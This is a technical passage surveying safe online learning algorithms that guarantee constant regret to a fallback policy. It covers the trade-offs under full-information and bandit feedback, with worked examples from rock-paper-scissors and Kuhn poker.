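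This accounting requires the restarts. A learned policy that continued from the previous phase would start the new one with a lead over the fallback, and it could lose that lead without violating its regret bound. Because the mixture weight doubles between phases, losing the lead would hurt the mixture twice as much as gaining it had helped. A fresh copy has no lead to lose, so its possible loss in the new phase is again at most R.

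The regret to the best action is much larger. Within a phase, the fallback falls at most 2R behind the best action, give or take one round, and the learned policy at most R, so any mixture of them is at most about 2R behind. The best single action over the whole run can't do better than the combined results of each phase's best action, so the regret over the run is at most the sum of the regrets in each phase. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore bound the total regret by 2R(log₂ R + 1). With R = 100 this is about 1,530, or 0.15 per round over 10,000 rounds.

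In the three-action example, action 1 loses 0.3 in every round, the other two actions each lose 0.4, and Hedge is the learned policy.

| Method, T = 10,000 | Loss to the fallback if it plays action 1 | Gain on the fallback if it plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge alone | 74 | 926 |
| (A,B)-Prod, η = 0.0152 | 0.7 | about 650 |
| Phased Aggression, R = 100 | 0.7 | about 41 |

The two safe methods protect a good fallback equally well. When the fallback is poor, (A,B)-Prod passes a mixture weight of one half after about 3,500 rounds. Phased Aggression has seven phases, and in each one the best action needs 2,000 rounds to build up a lead of 200, so the method would reach full weight only after 14,000 rounds. An operator with full information and a horizon of this size would do better with (A,B)-Prod.

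Phased Aggression, which holds the mixture weight constant for long stretches, matters more for later work. Müller and colleagues built their bandit algorithm on it, and they note that adapting the other full-information methods in the same way would not have given their result.

### What constant fallback regret costs

All these methods have a worst-case regret somewhat above order √T. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable. Even with two actions and full information, any algorithm with regret of order √T to the best action must, on some sequence, have regret of order √T to the average of all actions. If an algorithm's regret to the best action is at most √(T log T)/10, its regret to the average must grow at least as fast as T^0.02. An algorithm with constant regret to the fallback must therefore have a worst-case regret that exceeds √T by at least a factor that grows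 with the logarithm of T.

The proof builds a bad sequence for any given algorithm. When the algorithm shifts a lot of probability to the leading action, the other action wins the next round, so an algorithm that does this keeps losing on reversals, as Hedge does on the tie. When it shifts only a little, the leader wins again and the algorithm falls behind it.

The theorem gives only a weak lower bound. If an algorithm has regret of at most √T to the best action, the theorem's constants guarantee only that its regret to the average is at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ · √T. As Hu and colleagues note in *Three Worlds*, the theorem rules out combining order √T regret to the best action with logarithmic regret to the fallback, but does not determine how much more regret is necessary.

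A coin-flipping argument, which Kapralov and Panigrahy use for their own lower bound, gives sharper numbers. Let the fallback always play action 1. In every round a fair coin decides which of two actions loses 1 while the other loses 0. No learner can predict the coin, so its expected gain on the fallback is exactly zero. Suppose it promises a fallback regret of at most C and a regret to action 2 of at most B, on every sequence. Let S be the amount by which action 2 finishes ahead of the fallback. On each sequence the learner's gain must be at least −C and also at least S − B. These required gains can't average more than zero, which means that

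the average amount by which S exceeds B − C is at most C,

counting sequences where S stays below B − C as zero.

For T = 10,000, S is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 100, and the smallest possible B follows for each C.

| Fallback regret C | Smallest possible regret B to the other action |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 195 |
| 0.1 | 272 |

Cutting the fallback regret from 40 to 1 multiplies the other regret by about five, and cutting it further to 0.1 adds only 77 to the other regret. Large leads are very rare under fair coin flips, so a learner can ignore smaller leads and lose little. In general, keeping C constant requires B to be of order √(T ln T).

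Learners can achieve these values. *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) characterizes all achievable pairs for two actions and every horizon, and gives a strategy for each pair. In each round, the learner simulates the remaining rounds with fair coin flips and plays the alternative if the alternative finishes the simulated game far enough ahead. With C = 1 and T = 10,000, the learner plays the alternative in the first round with a probability of about 2.6%, compared with 1.5% for (A,B)-Prod and 1% for Phased Aggression.

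These figures also show how far the practical methods are from optimal. If the learned policy in (A,B)-Prod always plays action 2, the guarantee is 428, about twice the optimum of 195. Koolen confirms that regrets of √(T ln(1/π(a))) are achievable for two actions when T is large, and that the constant factor cannot be reduced. But this form still gives 303 where 195 is possible, and with equal priors it gives 83 for both actions where 40 is possible. He concludes that choosing a prior is a useful guide to unequal guarantees but not the final answer.

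The smallest possible B for C = 1 also depends on the fallback. If the fallback plays both actions with equal probability, each action's lead over it is half as large, and the smallest possible B falls from 195 to about 98. This follows from a 1965 result by Cover, which *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (Andoni and Panigrahy, 2013) restates. Cover showed that a learner can guarantee a given payoff for each final difference between the actions if those payoffs average zero under fair coin flips and don't change too steeply from one difference to the next.

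For more than two actions, Kapralov and Panigrahy settled the trade-off up to constant factors. Their algorithm has regret of order √(T log(AT)) to the best of A actions, while its fallback regret shrinks toward zero as a power of 1/(AT). Regret of order √(T log T) therefore doesn't always force the regret to the average to grow with T, a question Even-Dar and colleagues had left open. (A,B)-Prod with Hedge already achieves the optimal order for constant fallback regret, while Phased Aggression's regret bound to the best action is larger by a factor of about √(log T) when the number of actions is fixed.

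Their algorithm keeps a running sum of the alternative's leads over the fallback, gradually discounting older rounds. The mixture weight stays near zero until this sum is clearly larger than chance would explain, then rises quickly to 1. To handle many actions, they build a chain in which the learner protects the fallback while adding one action, then protects the resulting policy while adding the next, and so on. Koolen likewise found that the order of combination matters. A knockout tournament between pairs of actions adds regret of order √T at every level, so the total grows with log A, while the total for a chain with suitably unequal guarantees grows only with √(log A).

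Koolen's strategy depends on the number of rounds remaining, which an operator often doesn't know. Andoni and Panigrahy therefore studied rules that don't depend on the round number and that weight recent rounds more heavily than old ones. For two actions, they derive the exact trade-off curve here too, and their best symmetric rule has about 10% less regret than weighted majority, a close relative of Hedge. But they measure regret on discounted losses, so their curve doesn't bound the total undiscounted regret. COMPASS-Hedge, by Hu and colleagues, bounds that total without knowing T or R, but its bound on the fallback regret grows slowly with T.

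## Checking what is possible when only the chosen action is observed

The full-information methods fail under bandit feedback if the fallback always plays the same action. Playing that action reveals nothing about the others, so the learner has to try other actions to find out whether they are better. Each trial may increase fallback regret, and a constant limit on that regret allows only a few trials.

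### The price of a small regret to one action

Lattimore worked out how much this costs when rewards are stochastic and noisy. Let Bᵢ be the learner's largest expected regret to action i over all possible mean rewards. With A actions and T rounds, a learner can achieve a list of regrets B₁, …, B_A, up to constant factors, exactly when

Bᵢ ≥ min{ T, Σⱼ≠ᵢ T/Bⱼ } for every i.

With two actions, the condition is B₁B₂ ≥ T. If T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the learner's regret bounds for the two actions can be 100 and 100, 10 and 1,000, or 1 and 10,000. Regret can't exceed T, so the last pair gives no guarantee for the second action.

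With more actions, if the regret to the fallback is C, the regret to some other action must be at least (A − 1)T/C, up to constants. The learner gains little by ranking the other actions. For A = 10, T = 10,000 and C = 100, its regret can be 900 to each of the nine alternatives, or it can rise from 283 for its second choice to about 2,550 for its last.

### A proof with two environments

Lattimore's proof compares environments that differ only in an action the learner rarely plays. In a version with two actions and T = 10,000, the fallback always plays action 1, which loses 0.5 in every round. Action 2 loses 1 with probability 0.6 in the bad environment and 0.4 in the good one, and otherwise loses 0. The learner is guaranteed to have a fallback regret of at most 1.

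1. In the bad environment, each play of action 2 costs 0.1 on average, so the promise allows at most 10 plays on average.
2. Only these plays can tell the learner which environment it is in. Ten plays produce about six losses in the bad environment and four in the good one, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the results often mislead.
3. Pinsker's inequality limits how differently a learner can behave when its data look similar. Here, the average number of plays of action 2 can differ between the environments by at most T√(N·KL/2). N = 10 is the average number of plays in the bad environment, and KL ≈ 0.081 is the KL divergence between the results of a single play. The limit is about 6,370.
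4. In the good environment, the learner therefore plays action 2 at most about 6,380 times on average. It misses the better action in at least 3,620 rounds, at a cost of 0.1 each, so its regret to action 2 is at least 362.

For a general limit C and a difference ε between the actions, the learner can play action 2 up to C/ε times within the limit, but it needs on the order of 1/ε² plays to tell the environments apart. It therefore can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/C, and missing a difference of that size adds regret on the order of T/C. The best choice of ε gives a lower bound of about T/(27C) − C.

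With more actions, the learner must test each alternative separately, because playing one gives no information about another. Keeping the regret to action j down to Bⱼ requires tests that add regret on the order of T/Bⱼ when the fallback is best. Lattimore's condition contains a sum because this regret adds up across the alternatives.

A simple stop-loss rule comes close to the two-action bound. The learner plays action 2 until it has lost 1 more than the fallback would have, then plays the fallback forever, so its fallback regret can't exceed 1. If action 2 loses 1 with probability 0.38, it is better than the fallback by 0.12 per round, but a bad start still triggers the stop in about 38% of runs. The average regret is then about 450, close to the rule's worst case. Raising the stop to 10 cuts the worst case to about 42 but lets the fallback regret reach 10, so the product of the two regrets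 hardly changes.

The constants therefore matter at this horizon. With a fallback regret of 1, the other regret in this example has to be between about 360 and 450, not 10,000. But it grows in proportion to T, so over a million rounds the range is about 36,000 to 45,000, whereas the full-information optimum for the same fallback regret is about 2,700, even against an adversary.

The proof still works if the learner in this example knows that the fallback loses exactly 0.5. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for conservative bandits that holds even when the fallback's mean reward is known. If that mean is r and the learner may give up a fraction ε of it, the regret must be at least of order A/(εr) on some problem. This is AT/C with C = εrT, the total loss that the promise permits. Because C grows with T, the fractional promise avoids the linear regret that comes with a constant C. With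 five actions, r = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the permitted loss is 500 and AT/C is 100, less than the √(AT) ≈ 224 that applies without any promise.

### Algorithms that reach the limit

Unbalanced MOSS reaches Lattimore's limit for stochastic rewards. The original MOSS plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each play. The unbalanced version takes a list of target regrets Bᵢ, sets nᵢ = (T/Bᵢ)², and plays the action with the highest value of

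average reward + √( (4/Nᵢ) · ln₊(nᵢ/Nᵢ) ) − Bᵢ/T.

Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has played action i, and ln₊ is the logarithm, or zero where the logarithm is negative.

Suppose T = 10,000 and the targets are 10 for the fallback and 1,000 for the alternative. The algorithm subtracts 0.001 from the fallback's estimate and 0.1 from the alternative's. It may therefore miss an advantage of up to about 0.1 for the alternative, which would add up to a loss of 1,000 over the run. The alternative's bonus disappears after 100 plays, while the fallback's lasts for the whole run, so a few bad results don't stop the learner from choosing the fallback for long.

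Lattimore proves that the regret to each action i is at most 252Bᵢ for every achievable list of targets. The large constant makes the guarantee weak at ordinary horizons, but Unbalanced MOSS behaved as expected in simulations over 5,000 rounds. With two actions and targets of about 17 and 292, it did much better than MOSS when the favoured action was best and much worse when it wasn't. With ten actions and rising targets, it beat MOSS only when the best action was one of the first two.

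For adversarial rewards, Lattimore modifies Exp3, which is Hedge run on importance-weighted estimates. Such an estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability of observing it, and zero for every action the learner didn't play. The modified version starts with a weight of exp(−C²/(4AT)) on the fallback and uses the learning rate C/(2AT). Its fallback regret is at most C, and its regret to any other action is at most

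C/2 + (2AT/C) · ln( 4A(A − 1)T/C² ).

With two actions, T = 10,000 and C = 100, the fallback starts with 88% of the probability and the second bound is 882. The bound is informative only for C above about 21. At C = 10, for example, it exceeds T.

A large prior weight leads to linear regret when C is constant. This regret is avoidable with full information but not under bandit feedback, where this simple method comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. Lattimore left open whether an adversary makes the problem harder by that factor.

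Neither algorithm guarantees a fixed fraction of the fallback's reward after every round. Each takes a target for its loss over the whole run and may incur all of that loss early. If the fallback earns 0.5 per round and the learner must keep 90% of that, the permitted loss is 0.05 after one round and reaches 100 only at round 2,000. With C = 100 and two actions, the modified Exp3 plays the alternative in the first round with probability of about 12%. If the alternative earns nothing, the expected loss is 0.059, which already exceeds the permitted 0.05. Unbalanced MOSS tries every action once at the start. With four alternatives that earn nothing, it would have earned 0.5 after five rounds, when the 90% requirement is 2.25.

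Wu and colleagues criticise both algorithms on these grounds. They add that the return constraint doesn't hold with high probability either, and that both methods need the fallback's mean reward to be known. An operator needs this mean to turn a percentage into a target regret.

### The same trade-off for linear bandits

Actions often resemble each other, so a learner might learn about alternatives by making small changes to the fallback. *Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues, 2022) studies a case where this works. Each action is a point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the mean reward is a linear function of its coordinates. The learner receives a hint, an action that may be close to the best one, which serves as the fallback.

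They prove that a regret of C to the hint forces a regret of order dT/C to the best action on some problem. They also achieve this tradeoff up to logarithmic factors for C up to order √T, provided that rewards depend strongly enough on the action. The same tradeoff holds for d separate actions, but in the linear setting, protecting the hint can leave the order of the worst regret unchanged. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, a standard linear method has a regret of order d√T = 1,000, which is compatible with a regret of 100 to the hint. With ten separate actions, the standard regret is only about 316, and reducing the regret to the fallback to 100 raises the worst regret to about 1,000.

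The algorithm alternates between the hint and one nearby point, chosen at random, and compares their average rewards. Because the ball's surface is curved, a step of length s from a nearly optimal hint loses only on the order of s² in reward, but the comparison still helps show how far the hint is from the best action. Steps with s² of order 1/√T lose about √T in total. The algorithm then commits to the hint or switches to a standard method.

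The hint must be very good to be useful. Cutkosky and colleagues show that if playing the hint in every round would give regret of order d√T, no algorithm can use it to improve on that order. An algorithm with constant regret relative to the hint can still have linear regret relative to the best action.

The law also applies when the learner seeks low regret in a class of benign environments instead of favouring one action. In *Causal Bandits* (2024), the product of the regret in those environments and the regret in general environments must be at least of order AT, unless the general regret is linear.

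### Noise-free rewards and extra observations

The lower bound relies on noise in the rewards. If each action always gives the same reward, the learner knows an action's value after playing it once. It can try every alternative once, losing at most A − 1 in total reward, and then play the best action for the rest of the run.

It also depends on the learner having to play an action to observe it. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (2025) gives the example of a radio system that transmits on one channel while sensing another. In *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* (2018), the learner sees one additional loss per round, which is enough to avoid a different impossibility result about doing better on easy data. In either setting, the learner can observe the alternatives while playing the fallback, so the first step of the proof no longer limits what it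 learns.

With two actions, one extra observation per round gives full information. With more than two, the learner can observe one action at random each round and multiply its loss by A, which gives an estimate that is correct on average whatever the learner plays. (A,B)-Prod, the two-weight method for full information, can run on these estimates. With a learning rate of at most 1/(2A), its fallback regret stays below 1.4, and tuning the rate gives a regret of order √(AT ln T) to the best action over long runs. The decoupled-bandits paper cites a worst-case lower bound of order √(AT) even with the extra observations, the same as for standard bandits.

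In apple tasting, one action reveals the losses of both actions and the other reveals nothing. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a method that plays the uninformative action by default and starts probes of the revealing action at rate κ. Each probe ends once the revealing action's total loss since the probe began is no longer lower than the other action's. The method's regret is of order 1/κ + κT.

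If the fallback is the blind action, each probe adds at most about 1 to the regret against the fallback, so κT probes add at most about κT. The 1/κ term comes from the wait before a probe finds a better action. Setting κ = C/T gives regret of order C against the fallback and T/C against the better action, which is the same trade-off as Lattimore's. If the fallback is the revealing action, every round that plays it gives full information.

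### Why the fallback must cover the alternatives

Allowing the fallback regret to grow slowly with T doesn't help much if the fallback always plays one action. In *Three Worlds*, Hu and colleagues prove that, in this case, if the fallback regret is of order log T in every environment, then the regret to the best action must be of order T/log T in some environment. Their example has only two actions, independent random losses and a unique best action, so neither an adversary nor a large action set causes the difficulty.

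More precisely, they show that a fallback regret of at most C, with C between 1 and √T/30, forces a regret of at least T/(330C). The constant 330 is conservative. The earlier calculation gives about T/(27C), which exceeds √T after roughly 100,000 rounds when C = ln T.

The first step of the proof changes if the fallback sometimes plays action 2. If it does so with probability δ, a learner that follows it for T rounds observes action 2 about δT times without any fallback regret. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, that is about 1,000 plays instead of the 10 in the example above. Müller and colleagues show that, for a fixed δ, a learner can then achieve both constant fallback regret and regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The next section explains their algorithm.

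A small δ still leads to high worst-case regret. Müller and colleagues consider a fallback that plays two actions with probabilities 1 − δ and δ, and prove that any learner with constant fallback regret must have worst-case regret of order √(T/δ), less a smaller term. As before, the learner can't reliably detect a difference much below 1/√(δT) from δT plays, and missing such a difference for T rounds adds regret of √(T/δ). For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the values are as follows.

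| Coverage δ | Plays of the rarer action by the fallback | Difference that is hard to detect | Resulting regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.32 | 3,162 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

An operator can't avoid Lattimore's theorem by adding a little randomness to a fixed fallback. Playing an alternative with probability γ can cause regret of up to γT against the original policy over T rounds. Keeping that regret within 1 across 10,000 rounds therefore requires γ to be at most 0.0001, the value in the last row of the table.

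Many fallbacks cover some actions but not others. Müller and colleagues suggest running the learner on only the actions that the fallback plays. The learner then keeps its constant regret against the fallback and competes with the best strategy that uses only those actions, but it may miss a much better action that the fallback never plays. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the equilibrium strategy never takes certain actions, but its coverage of the rest is 1/3.

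## Running the mixture on importance-weighted feedback

Müller and colleagues run Phased Aggression under bandit feedback by learning from the observations provided by a fallback with full coverage. For example, a fallback that plays the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors tries each move about 3,300 times in 10,000 rounds. The mixture and phases are the same as in the full-information version, but the learner uses estimated losses.

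### The algorithm

The learner needs the fallback q, its coverage δ and the horizon T. It sets the regret threshold to

R = √(2T ln A)/δ

and starts with mixture weight α = 1/R and a uniform learned policy p̂₁. Each round t then has five steps.

1. The learner draws an action from the mixture pₜ = αp̂ₜ + (1 − α)q and observes its loss.
2. It estimates the losses of all actions. The estimate ℓ̂ₜ(a) is ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) for the action it played and zero for every other action.
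3. It updates the learned policy by mirror descent: p̂ₜ₊₁(a) ∝ p̂ₜ(a)·exp(−ηℓ̂ₜ(a)), with η = (ln A)/R.
4. It adds the estimates to a running total L̂(a) for the current phase and tests the fallback by computing q·L̂ − minₐ L̂(a), the fallback's estimated distance behind the best action.
5. If this distance exceeds 2R and α is below 1, it doubles α, up to a maximum of 1. It then starts a new phase with totals of zero and a uniform learned policy.

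In rock-paper-scissors, A = 3 and δ = 1/3. With T = 10,000, R is about 445 and the first mixture weight is about 0.002. If the learner stays in the first phase for the whole run, it draws from the learned policy only about 22 times. Nearly all the data used to train the learned policy therefore come from the fallback.

Suppose the opponent plays rock in the first round and the learner draws scissors. The loss is 1 and the probability of drawing scissors was 1/3, so the estimated loss for scissors is 3. The learned policy's probability of scissors falls from 33.3% to about 33.2%. If the learner draws paper instead, it wins, so all the estimates are zero and the learned policy stays the same.

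A single estimate is very rough, but it is right on average. Action a comes up with probability pₜ(a), and its estimate is then ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a). Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average is

pₜ(a) · ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a).

The learner estimates the loss of the action it draws by dividing the observed loss by the action's probability under the whole mixture, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the draw came from the fallback or the learned policy. For example, if an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.4, its estimate is 4 when it is drawn and 0 otherwise.

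### How coverage limits the estimates

While α is at most ½, the fallback has at least half the weight, so every action has a probability of at least δ/2. No estimate can then exceed 2/δ, which is 6 in the example. Exp3, the standard bandit version of Hedge, has no such limit because an action's probability can approach zero as its weight falls. A rare draw of that action can then produce an estimate in the thousands.

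The limit matters because mirror descent's regret depends on the squares of the estimates. For every fixed policy u,

Σₜ (p̂ₜ − u)·ℓ̂ₜ ≤ (ln A)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σₐ p̂ₜ(a) ℓ̂ₜ(a)².

Only one estimate per round is nonzero, and its square is at most 4/δ². The right-hand side is therefore at most (ln A)/η + 2ηT/δ² for any outcome of the random draws.

With the learning rate in step 3, each of these two terms equals R, so their sum is 2R. The published proof incorrectly bounds the sum by R. Replacing R with 2R in the weights and the test, while keeping the same learning rate, fixes the error. This changes the worst-case bound only by a constant factor, so the calculations below use the published R.

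The phase accounting then works on the estimated losses as it does with full information, so the learner's estimated loss exceeds the fallback's by at most 1. Because the estimates are correct on average, the learner's expected true regret against the fallback is also at most 1.

An unlucky series of draws may still make a good fallback look bad, so that the learner moves away from it too early. The bound of 1 already allows for this, since the test and the accounting use the same estimates. Such errors are very unlikely in the example. If every move loses ½ in every round, the estimated difference between the fallback and any one move has a standard deviation of about 71 after 10,000 rounds, while the test requires a difference of 890.

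### The last phases

The doubling rule can let estimates exceed their limit just before α reaches 1. If R were 513, the tenth phase would have α = 512/513, leaving the fallback a weight of only 0.002. An estimate could then reach 1,539 instead of 6.

Müller and colleagues deal with this in their appendix by assuming that R is a power of two. If it isn't, the learner runs the algorithm as if the horizon were longer, which raises R to the next power of two. The mixture weight then goes from ¼ to ½ to 1. In the example, R becomes 512, and there are at most ten phases. Hu and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof for *Prudent-Banker*. The assumption doesn't appear in either paper's pseudocode, so a programmer who copies only the pseudocode could miss it.

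Once α = 1, the learner no longer plays the fallback, and the limit of 2/δ no longer applies. The learner runs plain Exp3 with a learning rate of √(2 ln A/(AT)). Exp3's regret bound, √(2AT ln A), holds only on average over the draws, which is enough here because no test can end the last phase. In the example, the bound is 257. By the estimates, the nine earlier phases have already gained at least 511 over the fallback, more than enough to cover it.

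### Guarantees and the price of low coverage

The fallback regret is at most 1 on every loss sequence, and the worst-case regret is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The second bound holds because the learner's estimated loss exceeds that of the best action by at most 2R + 2 in each phase, and the number of phases grows only logarithmically with R.

The worst-case bound exceeds the lower bound of order √(T/δ) by a factor of √(1/δ), which is ten when δ = 0.01.

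For stochastic losses, Müller and colleagues match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors with a different algorithm. The learner starts by playing q and keeps a confidence interval for each action's mean reward. When one action's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner moves all of the lower action's probability to the action whose interval has the highest lower end. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, every such move is an improvement, so the learner's mean reward is at least the fallback's in every round. In each remaining run, the learner can lose at most T, which adds at most 1 to the average loss across runs.

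On nearly every run, this algorithm therefore also keeps the per-round promise on average over the learner's draw, with no loss allowance. But its regret bound has a second term of order (ln T)/δ². With δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this term alone is larger than T, so the bound is useful only over much longer runs.

For adversarial losses, Hu and colleagues close the gap up to logarithms. Without delays, *Prudent-Banker* has constant fallback regret and a worst-case regret of order √(T/δ). The saving comes from the squared estimates in the mirror-descent bound. The proof by Müller and colleagues allows for an estimate of 2/δ in every round, but large estimates are rare. An estimate can be as large as 1/pₜ(a) only when action a comes up, and this has probability pₜ(a). Averaging over the draw cancels one of the two factors of 1/pₜ(a) in the square, and the inner sum is at most 2/δ instead of 4/δ².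 The regret bound becomes

(ln A)/η + ηT/δ,

and the best η gives 2√(T ln A/δ), or 363 in the example.

This bound holds only on average, but the phase argument needs no more than that. If R is the average bound, the learner loses at most 2^(k−1) times the probability that phase k begins. This loss is offset by 2^k times the probability that the learner completes the phase, because the test certifies a gap of 2R. Phase k + 1 begins exactly when phase k is completed, so the offset from each phase cancels the loss from the next. Only the loss from the first phase remains, which is at most 1.

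### How long the mixture takes to pay off

The fallback gives strong protection from the start, but the guarantee against the best action is useful only over a long horizon. In the example, nine phases contributing 2R + 2 each and a final phase of Exp3 give a worst-case regret bound of about 9,490, only slightly below the maximum possible regret of 10,000.

This weakness affects easy problems too. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper is better than the equilibrium strategy by ½ per round, so the fallback falls 2R behind after 4R rounds. The learner has to repeat this for every doubling of its weight. The table shows results for the published settings, with R rounded up to a power of two and chance variation in the estimates left out.

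| Rounds T | R | Rounds per phase | Final mixture weight | Gain on the fallback | Gain from always playing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 2,048 | 0.03 | about 31 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 1 | about 6,800 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 1 | about 294,000 | 500,000 |

Exp3 on its own would gain at least 4,743 over 10,000 rounds against this opponent, but against a strong one it might lose up to 257 more than the fallback. At this horizon, Exp3 is the better choice for a player who can accept that risk. The mixture makes more sense for a player who will play a million rounds or who can't accept an extra loss of 257.

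### Fallbacks that leave actions out

If the fallback never plays some actions, δ = 0. The operator can then either restrict the learner to the actions the fallback plays, so that the learner competes only with policies using those actions, or change the fallback to play every action.

Restriction can also help when the fallback plays an action very rarely, because the proof requires coverage only for actions that the learned policy may choose. However small q(a) is, q(a)/pₜ(a) is at most 1/(1 − α), so the fallback's own estimated loss is at most 2 in any round when α ≤ ½.

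Suppose a fallback plays three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and T = 10,000. If the learned policy may choose all three, R is about 148,000 and the learner can never leave the first phase. If the learned policy may choose only the first two, R is about 295. The fallback can still play the third action occasionally. The learner can no longer switch to that action, but it had almost no data on it.

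The alternative is to smooth the fallback by giving each missing action a probability of δ. If the original policy always plays one action, the smoothed policy can have regret of up to (A − 1)δT against it. The learner's constant regret guarantee applies only to the smoothed fallback.

With A = 2, δ = 0.001 and T = 1,000,000, smoothing can increase the loss relative to the original fallback by up to 1,000. A bound of order √T/δ is then 1,000,000, which equals T and so guarantees nothing. The better bound, of order √(T/δ), is about 31,600 before constants and logarithms. Exp3 without a fallback has regret of at most 1,665 against each action. Compared with Exp3, smoothing therefore reduces the possible loss relative to the original fallback from 1,665 to about 1,000, but makes the bound for the other action about 19 times as large.

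Smoothing also performs poorly at other values of δ. If the operator accepts a loss of C against the original fallback, smoothing with δ = C/T gives a regret of order T/√C to the other action. Lattimore's method, which gives the fallback a larger starting weight, achieves T/C up to a logarithmic factor. With C = 100 and a million rounds, these regrets are on the order of 100,000 and 10,000. Smoothing wastes part of the allowed loss because the learner must also keep its regret to the smoothed policy constant, which the operator never asked for.

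The calculation changes if the existing system already randomises. A website that sends 1% of its visitors to randomly chosen pages already has a smoothed fallback and has accepted the loss in performance from those random choices.

### Equilibrium strategies as fallbacks

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' strategies also swaps their payoffs.

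An equilibrium strategy loses nothing on average in such a game, so a learner with this fallback loses at most a constant amount in expectation over the whole match. In rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, the payoff ranges from −$1 to $1, so one unit on the 0-to-1 loss scale is worth $2. A fallback regret of at most 1 therefore limits the expected loss to $2, however long the match.

An adaptive adversary usually makes comparison with the fallback difficult, because the fallback might have faced different losses if it had run from the start. This application avoids that problem because its fallback is an equilibrium strategy, which would have lost nothing on average whatever the opponent did. The $2 limit therefore means the same thing against an opponent who reacts.

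The possible winnings are less certain. If the opponent's strategies don't depend on the learner's play and some fixed reply wins an amount proportional to T, the learner does too over a long match. An adaptive opponent could notice that it is losing and return to the equilibrium. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a safe learner can win from such an opponent in a zero-sum game.

### Games with several steps

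In poker, a player makes several decisions per hand without seeing the opponent's cards. An *information set* is a set of situations that look the same to the player, such as all those where the player holds a Queen and the opponent has just bet. A policy gives the probability of each action at each information set.

The expected loss isn't linear in these probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late decision depends on earlier ones. Müller and colleagues therefore use μ(x, a), the product of the player's own action probabilities along the path to information set x, up to and including action a. The expected loss is linear in μ, so the learner can again mix, estimate and test.

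To play the mixture, the learner can draw one of the two policies before the hand, choosing the learned policy with probability α, and follow it to the end. After the hand, it has seen one path through the game. At each pair (x, a) on this path, it divides the observed loss by μₜ(x, a), and sets all other estimates to zero. Full information would be unrealistic, since the learner would have to know what the opponent would have done in situations that never arose.

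The mirror-descent penalty also has to match the tree's structure. It sums the KL divergences at each information set, weighted by how likely the player is to reach it. In the last phase, the learner switches to a different weighting that accounts for the number of information sets that follow each action. Using the first weighting throughout would increase the regret bound by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of information sets.

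The algorithm requires the structure of the game as input, but not the probabilities of chance events. Its fallback regret is again at most 1. Its worst-case regret is of order √(XH³T)/δ up to logarithmic factors, where X is the number of information sets and H is the number of steps.

Coverage is harder to obtain in these games because δ now refers to whole sequences of choices. A fallback that picks between two actions with equal probability at each of three decisions has a coverage of 1/8. With ten such decisions, its coverage is about 0.001. The lower bound of order √(T/δ) still applies, so this method suits short games or fallbacks that make few random choices.

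### The Kuhn poker experiments

Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on a symmetric version of Kuhn poker with one-dollar stakes. They limited the learner to the equilibrium's actions and compared it with the equilibrium strategy and with ordinary mirror descent. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over five repetitions.

The three methods first played against each other. The equilibrium strategy and the mixture lost no money, and both won a significant amount from mirror descent.

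They then used three weak opponents. The first played the equilibrium except that it always bet with a Jack, the lowest card. The second raised or called only with a King or a Queen. The third played at random in 20% of the rounds and followed the equilibrium in the rest.

Against the first two opponents, the mixture earned about as much as the equilibrium strategy for a while, then won at a nearly optimal rate. Mirror descent eventually won at the same rate, but it lost money early in the match. Against the third opponent, the mixture did slightly better than the equilibrium strategy, while mirror descent again lost money first and then gained at the same rate.

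The appendix varies how often the third opponent plays at random. At 5%, mirror descent lost money throughout and the mixture won steadily. At 50%, which made the opponent weakest, mirror descent eventually overtook the mixture because it could use actions outside the equilibrium and the mixture could not.

The results for the first two opponents are hard to reconcile with the theorem's settings. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets across the two seats, and each player makes at most two decisions per hand. With these values and 1,000 rounds, the formula for R gives about 2,190, so the fallback would have to fall 4,380 behind before the mixture weight could rise. On the theorem's scale, the loss per hand is at most 2, so the gap could hardly exceed 2,000 over the whole match. The experiments must have used a lower threshold, so they don't test the setting for which the limit of 1 holds.

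The *Prudent-Banker* experiment without delays raises the same problem. The mixture weight rose to 1 and stayed there, but with 100 actions and δ = 0.001 the published threshold is about 94,000, which losses of at most 1 per round can't reach in the experiment's 50,000 rounds. Both groups therefore seem to have needed less cautious settings to show any learning. An operator who uses such settings should treat the constant bound as a design goal and measure the actual loss relative to the fallback in simulation.

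### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Earlier work on games defined safety more strictly. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) developed algorithms that depart from the equilibrium while guaranteeing the value of the game, which is the average payoff an equilibrium strategy secures. In a symmetric game, this means an expected loss of zero.

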